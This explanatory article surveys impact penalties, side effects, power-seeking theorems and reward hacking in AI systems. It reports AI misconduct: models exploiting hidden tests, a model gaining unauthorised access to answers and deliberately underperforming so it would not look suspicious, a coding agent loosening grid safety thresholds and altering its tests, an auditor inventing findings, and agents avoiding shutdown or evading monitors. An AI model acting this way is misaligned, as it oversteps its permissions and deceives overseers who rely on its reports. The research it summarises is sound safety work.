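# Penalising unnecessary action and change in AI reward functions, and how unrestrained maximisers behave

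## Reward functions, side effects and the idea of a penalty for change

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes its surroundings. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Designers usually reward the agent for doing a job, such as carrying a box or winning a game, which gives it no reason to prefer a modest method to a drastic one. A maximiser, meaning an agent that picks the available plan with the highest expected reward, will break furniture to finish a second sooner if finishing sooner adds to its reward and keeping the furniture intact does not. Designers can address this by penalising change, penalising effort, or limiting how hard the agent optimises.

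### A robot, a box and a vase

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. They wrote that if the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

The *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in one time step, such as stepping ahead or stepping aside. One action, the no-op, is to do nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. The *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each action a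 in each state s. The states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model.

Later rewards count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a further factor of γ for every step the agent has to wait for it. The *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a, however foolish, and acts as well as possible afterwards:

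Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E stands for the average over the states that might come next.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for delivering the box and 0 for everything else, and that γ is 0.9. The straight route takes four steps, starting with one through the vase, and the route around it takes six. Stepping ahead then has a Q-value of 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, because the delivery comes three steps after the first one. Stepping aside has a Q-value of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.90. A maximiser chooses the action with the higher Q-value, so it walks through the vase.

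A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) restricts the term to effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. Breakages by an agent that is still learning belong to a separate problem, safe exploration. The broken vase is a side effect rather than a malfunction, because the robot gains 1.39 by going through the vase and a more skilled robot would do so more reliably.

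### What a task reward leaves out

A negative reward for breaking the vase would not stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption elsewhere. They suggested that the designer wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

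In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, in classical AI, which represented knowledge as sentences in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add "frame axioms" stating what each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. Logicians eventually found workable ways to express the "common sense law of inertia" instead, a default under which a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. The narrow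 technical problem is now more or less solved.

Their solution does not directly help the robot's designer, who needs a system that prefers things to stay the same rather than one that only predicts what will. A robot that predicts the broken vase in perfect detail will still break it. But the designer can reuse the idea of a default. A penalty for change acts as a law of inertia for preferences, so that the robot leaves each thing as it is unless the task offers enough reward to justify disturbing it.

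Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward into R_task, which covers the job, and R_env, which covers how the agent should treat its environment whatever the job is. Designers tend to get R_task roughly right because they built the agent for that job and have thought about it. Most omissions are in R_env, which has to cover everything else that could happen.

Penalising change can stand in for R_env because the places where people live and work are "already optimized for what humans want", as Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. If a vase stands unbroken in a room that people cross every day, they have presumably been walking round it. A designer could never list everything people want to keep, but can use the present arrangement as a rough record of it. Amodei and colleagues similarly reasoned that a random change to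 such an environment is more likely to be very bad than very good.

That argument is about averages, and Lindner and colleagues call the resulting penalty only a "coarse approximation" of R_env. Shah and colleagues tested two penalties for change in small simulated rooms. In a room with a vase, an agent with only the task reward walked through it, while agents with either penalty went round. In another room, a toy train would stop after ten time steps unless the robot put in a fresh battery. The people in the scenario wanted the train to keep running, but the task reward covered only reaching a door. Both penalised agents let the train stop, because inserting the battery counted as a change. Another method, which infers people's wishes from the state in which they left the room, did supply the battery. However, it broke a vase that stood well away from any path a person would have taken,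 because an intact vase there was no evidence that anyone had avoided it. The penalised agents spared that vase. A blanket penalty for change can therefore protect things the task reward leaves out, but it also discourages useful changes that the reward doesn't mention.

### The general formula

Most proposals fit one pattern:

R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b)

The baseline b is a state for comparison, such as the room as the robot found it or as it would be if the robot had stood still. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state s and the baseline into a number, perhaps by counting altered objects or estimating how many situations the agent can no longer reach. The penalty strength λ sets how much a unit of change counts against the task reward. The notation varies between papers. Krakovna and colleagues write β for the strength, and *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*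 (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the whole expression as U = u − μR, where u is the task and R is the impact.

In the robot's case, let a broken vase count as d = 1, let the robot pay once, on the step when the vase breaks, and set λ to 2. Stepping ahead is now worth 7.29 − 2 = 5.29, which is less than the 5.90 for stepping aside, and the robot goes round. (The delivered box is a change as well. A crude measure would charge for it, but on either route.)

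Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with a second case, in which an agent's job is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the agent can't make an omelette without doing it, so they prefer a penalty to a hard constraint. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would save the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, no matter how large the reward for making one. A penalty allows an irreversible change when the reward is large enough. If the omelette earns 10 and takes three eggs, each counting as d = 1, then at λ = 2 the penalty is 6 and cooking still yields a net reward of 4, ignoring discounting.

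The same figures show that the agent's behaviour depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. At λ = 1 the vase route scores 6.29 and the robot goes back to breaking vases. At λ = 4 the penalty for breaking the eggs is 12 and the cook leaves them unbroken. Only a strength between about 1.4 and 3.3 gives the wanted behaviour in both cases. The formula does not mark the eggs as intended and the vase as an accident. The agent distinguishes them only by how much task reward each breakage brings, so it would still break the vase for a sufficiently valuable short cut. Armstrong and Levinstein guarded against this by putting an upper bound on u, at a level that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and no bound on the impact term. Task reward can then never outweigh unlimited impact.

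### Where the idea came from

Planning researchers studied side effects long before this formula was written. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) described a software agent that is told to reduce disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. They proposed two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to bring about a specified condition and overrides the user's orders, so an agent that can free disk space only by destroying valuable files should refuse. A "restore" constraint tells the agent to tidy up at the end, for example by recompressing files it had to open, but the task takes priority if the two conflict. For both, a person must specify in advance which conditions the agent should avoid or restore.

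Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for a measure that needed no such list of valued things. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), he imagined an AI that writes the program for a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The penalty compares the future expected if the program gets through with the future expected if it is erased. Since no two such futures match in every detail, Armstrong suggested comparing them on a huge number of unrelated quantities, from the GDP of every country to the pesticide used on strawberries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments that a powerful AI might deploy technology on a massive scale just to keep all those quantities as expected. Armstrong's paper with Levinstein, dated 2015 and posted two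 years later, developed the proposal and gave it the form U = u − μR.

Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (March 2016) lists research problems for a hypothetical general AI that could "paint all cars pink" without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. Yudkowsky's low-impact agent would paint the cars while affecting everything else as little as possible. The hope was that "few side effects" would have a simpler core than a complete list of bad effects, which would have to cover most of what people value.

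*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out later that year and brought the question into mainstream machine learning, using an office-cleaning robot as its example instead of a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues cited Armstrong's 2012 post, not Yudkowsky, for the idea of low-impact agents. They added a practical reason to treat side effects as one general problem, which was that a penalty that works for one robot might transfer to another with a different job. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also proposed an experiment in which an agent has to move a block in a toy environment with many vases. The layout changes every episode, to test whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

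### Acting less, changing less and searching less

"Keep it small" can refer to how much the agent does, how much it changes, or how hard it searches for a plan. The robot example shows that limiting one of these does not necessarily limit the others.

An effort penalty reduces an agent's reward according to the size, energy or number of its actions, or the planning they require, whatever their effects. It would give the robot more reason to break the vase, because the route through the vase takes fewer steps. Discounting already favours the faster route. *Impact Regularization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that earns a time-discounted reward for crossing a room and whose best policy is to sprint, making a huge mess on the way. Care often takes extra effort, and an impact penalty leads the robot to take two extra steps and leave the vase standing.

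Limits on search need not alter the reward at all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes two common ways to handle badly specified rewards. Developers either stop the training early or keep the agent's policy close to a base policy, as they do when they train a language model by reinforcement learning but hold it near its original pretrained version. A robot that stays close to the way people carry boxes will probably walk round the vase because people do, although its reward still contains no term for vases. But a robot that simply accepts the first adequate plan may go through the vase if that is the first plan it finds. Drastic plans are also not always laborious or hard to find. Amodei and colleagues mention a button that cuts the power to a million houses, which a robot could press with a single small movement.

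## Why a pure maximiser prefers any plan that scores higher, however elaborate

A maximiser ranks plans by expected reward alone, so a plan's length, resource use or oddity matters only if it changes that reward. A maximiser will choose a plan a thousand times more complicated than the alternative if the complicated plan scores even slightly higher. The robot with the box favoured the shorter route only because of discounting, without which a maximiser has no reason to keep its plans short.

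### Filling a cauldron

The usual example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. In *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky imagined an advanced agent whose task is to fill a cauldron. The reward is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A plan's expected reward is then the probability that it leaves the cauldron full.

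Suppose the agent can pour four buckets of water into the cauldron and switch itself off. This works with probability 0.999, failing only because of accidents such as a hidden crack. The agent could instead build helpers that copy themselves and keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes water. If the helpers raise the probability to 0.9999, the maximiser builds them even if they flood the workshop, because its reward doesn't include the state of the floor. Most people would weigh the flood against the extra 0.0009 and decide the helpers weren't worth it.

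The agent might not stop at the first workforce either. If each doubling of the workforce halved the remaining risk, the probability would rise from 0.9999 to 0.99995 and then to 0.999975, and each step would be an improvement. Expansion ends when the agent runs out of materials, or when extra helpers cause as many failures as they prevent.

A competent designer can overlook such a plan. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how this happens. The designer considers a set of plans, Π_N, and correctly concludes that one of them, π₁, has the highest proxy reward U in that set and is also good by their own standard, V. In the cauldron case, π₁ is to pour in four buckets. The designer therefore builds an agent that maximises U. But the agent searches a larger set, Π_M, which contains a plan π₀ with a higher U than π₁ and a much lower V.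 Testing may not reveal π₀, because an agent under development may not yet have the means to carry it out.

Arbital's example is a 2009 proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to reward an AI for getting better at compressing its sensory data. Schmidhuber expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts very regular strings of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The strings would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing.

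A more intelligent agent would not necessarily avoid the mistake. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that such a machine might correctly predict that people would disapprove. It would still go ahead, because leaving resources for other uses would lower its chance of finding a proof.

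### Why simple patches fail

The designer might forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, which is enough for four ten-litre buckets. The agent can then use that allowance to make a small helper that builds other helpers, and the workshop floods as before. Counting whatever the helpers move would prevent this, but the agent might then pay people to carry the water. Arbital calls this pattern the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Once a designer rules out the best-scoring plan, the next-best is often a similar plan with the same fault.

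Another patch, capping the reward, does not by itself stop an agent from preferring elaborate plans. An agent that earns something for every bucket will prefer 4,000 buckets to four, and a pass/fail reward removes that incentive. But the cauldron's reward was already pass/fail, and the agent still built the workforce to make passing more likely. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on the task reward helps only because they pair it with an impact penalty.

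A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.999, it has no reason to prefer either the workforce or the four buckets, so the outcome depends on which plan its search finds first. If the part of the agent that proposes plans favours those that take up the least disk space, it may propose a crude instruction to keep pouring before a careful one to measure, pour and stop. Building a second agent that maximises the reward is also an acceptable plan. The satisficer's final choice no longer favours extreme plans, but an earlier stage of its planning can still do so.

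*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a less fanciful example, in which a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for code that passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could prohibit both tricks but could not list every other trick in advance, just as they could not list everything the robot might break.

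The paper estimates how much information a designer would have to convey to make the reward safe for a fully capable agent. Under its assumptions, the proxy reward must carry at least (1/p) × D bits of information about what the designer wants. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Each possible outcome has some probability of being achieved by a capable agent that tries for it, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. When p is small, the designer's favourite outcome will probably be unattainable, so the reward has to identify many fallbacks. For the coding agent, a single outcome might take terabytes to describe, and the reward might have to identify millions or billions of outcomes.

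The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People's preferences are more regular than that, so a designer who conveys that blackouts are bad rules out a vast number of outcomes at once. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of outcomes with equal value, but the groups must still be unrelated to each other. The estimate of billions therefore rests on an assumption that real preferences only partly satisfy.

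### Variables the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If a maximiser can gain a little more of something the objective includes by giving up a little of something the objective omits, it will keep making that trade until the omitted variable reaches a limit or the trade no longer raises the score. Russell wrote "often" because a variable with no bearing on the objective gets no such push.

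The AI researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could produce the most smiles by filling space with molecule-sized smiling faces, since the goal didn't specify their size and smaller faces leave room for more. He used the term *edge instantiation* for this tendency of the best-scoring solution to lie at an edge of what is possible, far from the ordinary case the designer had in mind.

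Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's observation into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes use shared resources, so a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents them from all rising together. The proxy reward covers only J of the attributes, where J < L. The agent keeps increasing the proxy reward until it approaches the highest attainable value, or for ever if there is no highest value.

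Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so the true utility is the sum of four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below zero, and the agent takes equally from the two attributes that the proxy omits:

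| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first trades of diversity for revenue are good. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget, enough to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. The last trades are terrible, since lowering diversity from 1 to 0 frees only one unit, which raises revenue from 7 to about 7.07. The agent makes all of them because each one increases the proxy reward.

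Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged. That result alone does not imply disaster, and in the table the designer ends up only 1.9 worse off than at the start.

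Their main theorem gives conditions under which the true utility eventually falls below any given level. The first is that, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. This holds, for example, if the costs and benefits of the attributes add up, no attribute is almost free, and each yields less and less utility per unit of budget as it grows. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem applies to any search method that eventually brings the proxy reward to its maximum.

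The model leaves out important cases in which attributes don't all compete for one budget. For example, an intact vase and a delivered box conflict only if the vase is in the way. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy reward as the results come in.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then considered an agent that has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If the proxy reward values the included attributes correctly for that starting point, every gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true utility. This supports the idea behind an impact penalty, but in the table's example the agent can't improve anything, because diversity and well-being at 7 take up 98 of the 100 units and revenue and engagement already use the other two. The agent avoids the fall to 14.1 but never reaches 20. To get there, the designer would have to keep changing which attributes the agent may trade, each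 time pairing the one worth most per unit of budget with the one worth least. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure leads to the best attainable state. They also acknowledged how hard it is to make an agent hold steady "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

### Keeping options open

In a passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces, Russell also predicted that any sufficiently capable system would protect its own existence and acquire resources to succeed at its task. The cauldron agent's workforce would be useful for almost any other goal too. The claim that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means is called *instrumental convergence*.

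Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They defined the power of a state as the average value that an agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value function introduced earlier, and E here is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

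The theorems describe what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of two places there, and only long-run reward counts. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutting down is optimal in the two assignments that give the shutdown state 3, and entering the room is optimal in the other four. More generally, suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after the first include a relabelled copy of the options after the second. Across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, the first action is then optimal at least as often as the second.

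A related theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state they can't leave, while staying active usually lets them reach many others. In the game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score.

Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so most reward functions favour leaving it alone. The robot with the box is an exception, so knowing what most reward functions favour is not enough to predict what an agent with a particular reward function will do.

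The proofs apply only to agents that act optimally in fully observed environments with the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjectured that agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli no longer required agents to act optimally. Their results apply to many decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

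### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute its implications. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not support the claim that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown is a much weaker tendency than seizing control. Power in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad adds that an agent may have values that outweigh the usefulness of power, just as a person who could use more money may still refuse to rob a bank.

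Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender of the shutdown argument could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the shutdown argument relies on that number.

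Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling reward functions reveals little about real agents. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could rob, blackmail or murder her instead. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but that does not mean the person came close to becoming a criminal. Upbringing and training make some values far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this in their paper, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some shuffles are more likely than others. But they argued that it may still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. By 2024 Turner no longer endorsed the speculation in an informal account of the theorems, but still held that its technical explanations were correct.

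Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the instrumental convergence claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts do not support the alarming version of the claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim without assuming that agents add up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most final goals, but that this often does little to predict what an agent will choose. In many choices, such as between money and knowledge, we cannot say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about whichever outcome it prefers.

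The cauldron argument does not depend on this dispute. If the designer's particular reward function leaves out the state of the floor, the maximiser floods the workshop, whatever most other reward functions would lead it to do.

### What remains for a bounded agent

Real agents have limited time, knowledge and computing power, which affects some steps of the argument more than others. Ranking plans requires little of any of these. An agent that has thought of only two plans will still choose the workforce if it expects that plan to score higher.

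Finding an elaborate plan is harder for a maximiser than preferring it once found. An agent that considers only ways of pouring water will never think of making self-copying helpers. It will behave well only because its search is narrow, and that safety will be lost if the search widens.

The agent also has to know that the elaborate plan is better. A plan with more parts normally has more ways to fail, and the workforce scores higher only because the example stipulates that it is more reliable. Detecting a difference of 0.0009 takes a very accurate model of the world. If the agent simulated the four-bucket plan 1,000 times, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures, which would make the plan look perfect. An agent whose estimates are off by 0.01 can't tell the two plans apart, but that doesn't make it favour the simple one. Picking the highest of many uncertain estimates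 tends to select plans that the agent has overrated, and a long plan gives it more chances to make a mistake. Small gains are therefore a weak reason to expect elaborate plans from a bounded agent. It can detect large gains, such as those from loosening the safety thresholds on a power grid, without such precise estimates.

The worst results in the formal models also occur only when the agent optimises fully. In the recommendation example, stopping partway would leave the designer with 20 instead of 14.1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a similar point about competence. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

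The paper's theorem about the middle ground, called "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a set of harmless default policies. (Here λ is the pressure to optimise, not the strength of an impact penalty.) If some of the default policies sometimes turn out better than others, then there is some proxy reward and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than the defaults, however little information the designer can convey. The proof shows that such a level exists, but not how to find it.

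## Whether trained AI systems behave like pure maximisers

Developers train a neural network by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do not write a maximiser's ranking of plans into it. The claim that this process selects whatever behaviour scores highest is separate from the claim that the trained system itself pursues reward.

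Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a related distinction between reward hacking and reward-seeking. A model hacks its reward when it earns high reward through actions its designers did not intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. In a well-known early case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. It hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A coding model might seek reward without hacking it. It might notice that it could hard-code the answers to the tests, predict that a grader would catch this, and solve the problem properly. Its developers would see the behaviour they wanted, but the model might cheat if it expected nobody to check.

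### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent without becoming what the agent wants. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which in their simplest form adjust the network after each attempt by

Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to change θ that makes the action more likely. The advantage A is how much better the attempt scored than expected, and η sets the size of the step. Reward enters only through A, which the training program computes outside the network, so the network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it.

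Suppose an agent earns reward for eating pizza. Training strengthens whatever computations led it to the pizza, such as recognising one and walking towards it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent had them and they led to high-scoring actions. Turner's test for a "reward optimizer" is whether the agent reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward, and Turner expected that most trained agents would not. By the same reasoning, a robot that walks through vases may just have learned to walk straight ahead.

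Critics pointed to agents that plan, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero. It searches through future moves and favours those with the best estimated result, so its objective is part of how it chooses. In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no such planning step.

Another reply starts from Turner's account of the mechanism. If reasoning about the grader leads to higher scores, the update rule will strengthen that reasoning like any other useful computation. A language model's earlier training includes text about reward functions and graders, so such reasoning can occur from the start of reinforcement learning. Experiments are needed to determine whether training then strengthens it.

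### What stronger optimisation does to the true objective

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when more capable agents train on the same faulty reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, including controlling traffic and managing blood sugar. They varied the agents' network size, training length, and how precisely the agents could act and observe. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

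In one simulation, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed across all cars. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, because merging would have slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey. Stopping was also a simpler behaviour than merging. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning of it.

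In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar effect in language models. Developers often score answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to reproduce its judgements. They then optimised answers against a small model, the proxy, and checked the results with the large one.

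One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The true score, counted from the starting level, closely followed these curves:

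Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the damage from over-optimisation, and each method has its own pair. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the figures are:

| Answers sampled | Distance d | True score |
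|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table. Larger proxies gave higher peaks, but a larger language model gained less from the optimisation and did not over-optimise more, so the results do not simply repeat Pan and colleagues' finding about capability.

Best-of-n sampling also shows that the damage depends little on a system pursuing reward. The model that writes the answers never changes, and all the harm comes from the experimenter's choice among them. Both studies support the claim about selection but do not show what a trained system pursues.

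### Exploits in recent models

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable, and that some have caused incidents outside the laboratory.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a model did more than its task required. In one, the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In the other, reported by Anthropic in April 2026, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately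 submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model, the auditor, to interview other models and uncover bad behaviour. They tried one reward for how concerning the findings were and another for identifying a behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and gave the auditor some targets with nothing to find. The new reward was more robust, and the auditor, a small model, matched a much larger one.

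Penalising the exploits is less reliable. Hu and colleagues warn that if developers subtract reward whenever an automated monitor flags a hack, training can favour hacks that the monitor misses. Instead, they confine what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This prevented hacks in their experiments, including some that the monitors could not detect, but they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

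In these cases the extra work brought a substantial gain or seemed likely to. None of them shows a model making a great effort for an improvement as small as the cauldron agent's 0.0009.

### Measuring what a model pursues

Behaviour alone doesn't show what a model is pursuing, because an exploit may come from a narrow habit and good behaviour may come from an accurate guess about the grader. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, by the end of one training run, a model's reasoning about tests and grading was sometimes very elaborate, and researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training or under evaluation.

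Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as a fact. They did not put the preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised this as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.

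An early version of the method failed. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers solved this by setting two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers double ones, and another copy to believe the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

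Δ = logit R(grader wants f, leadership does not) − logit R(leadership wants f, grader does not)

R is the share of programs with feature f, and logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated this for three aspects of coding style and for every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority. The method mostly identified the right authority. It did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean.

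They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew during the run. Its preferences among the others changed much less, so it was not just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

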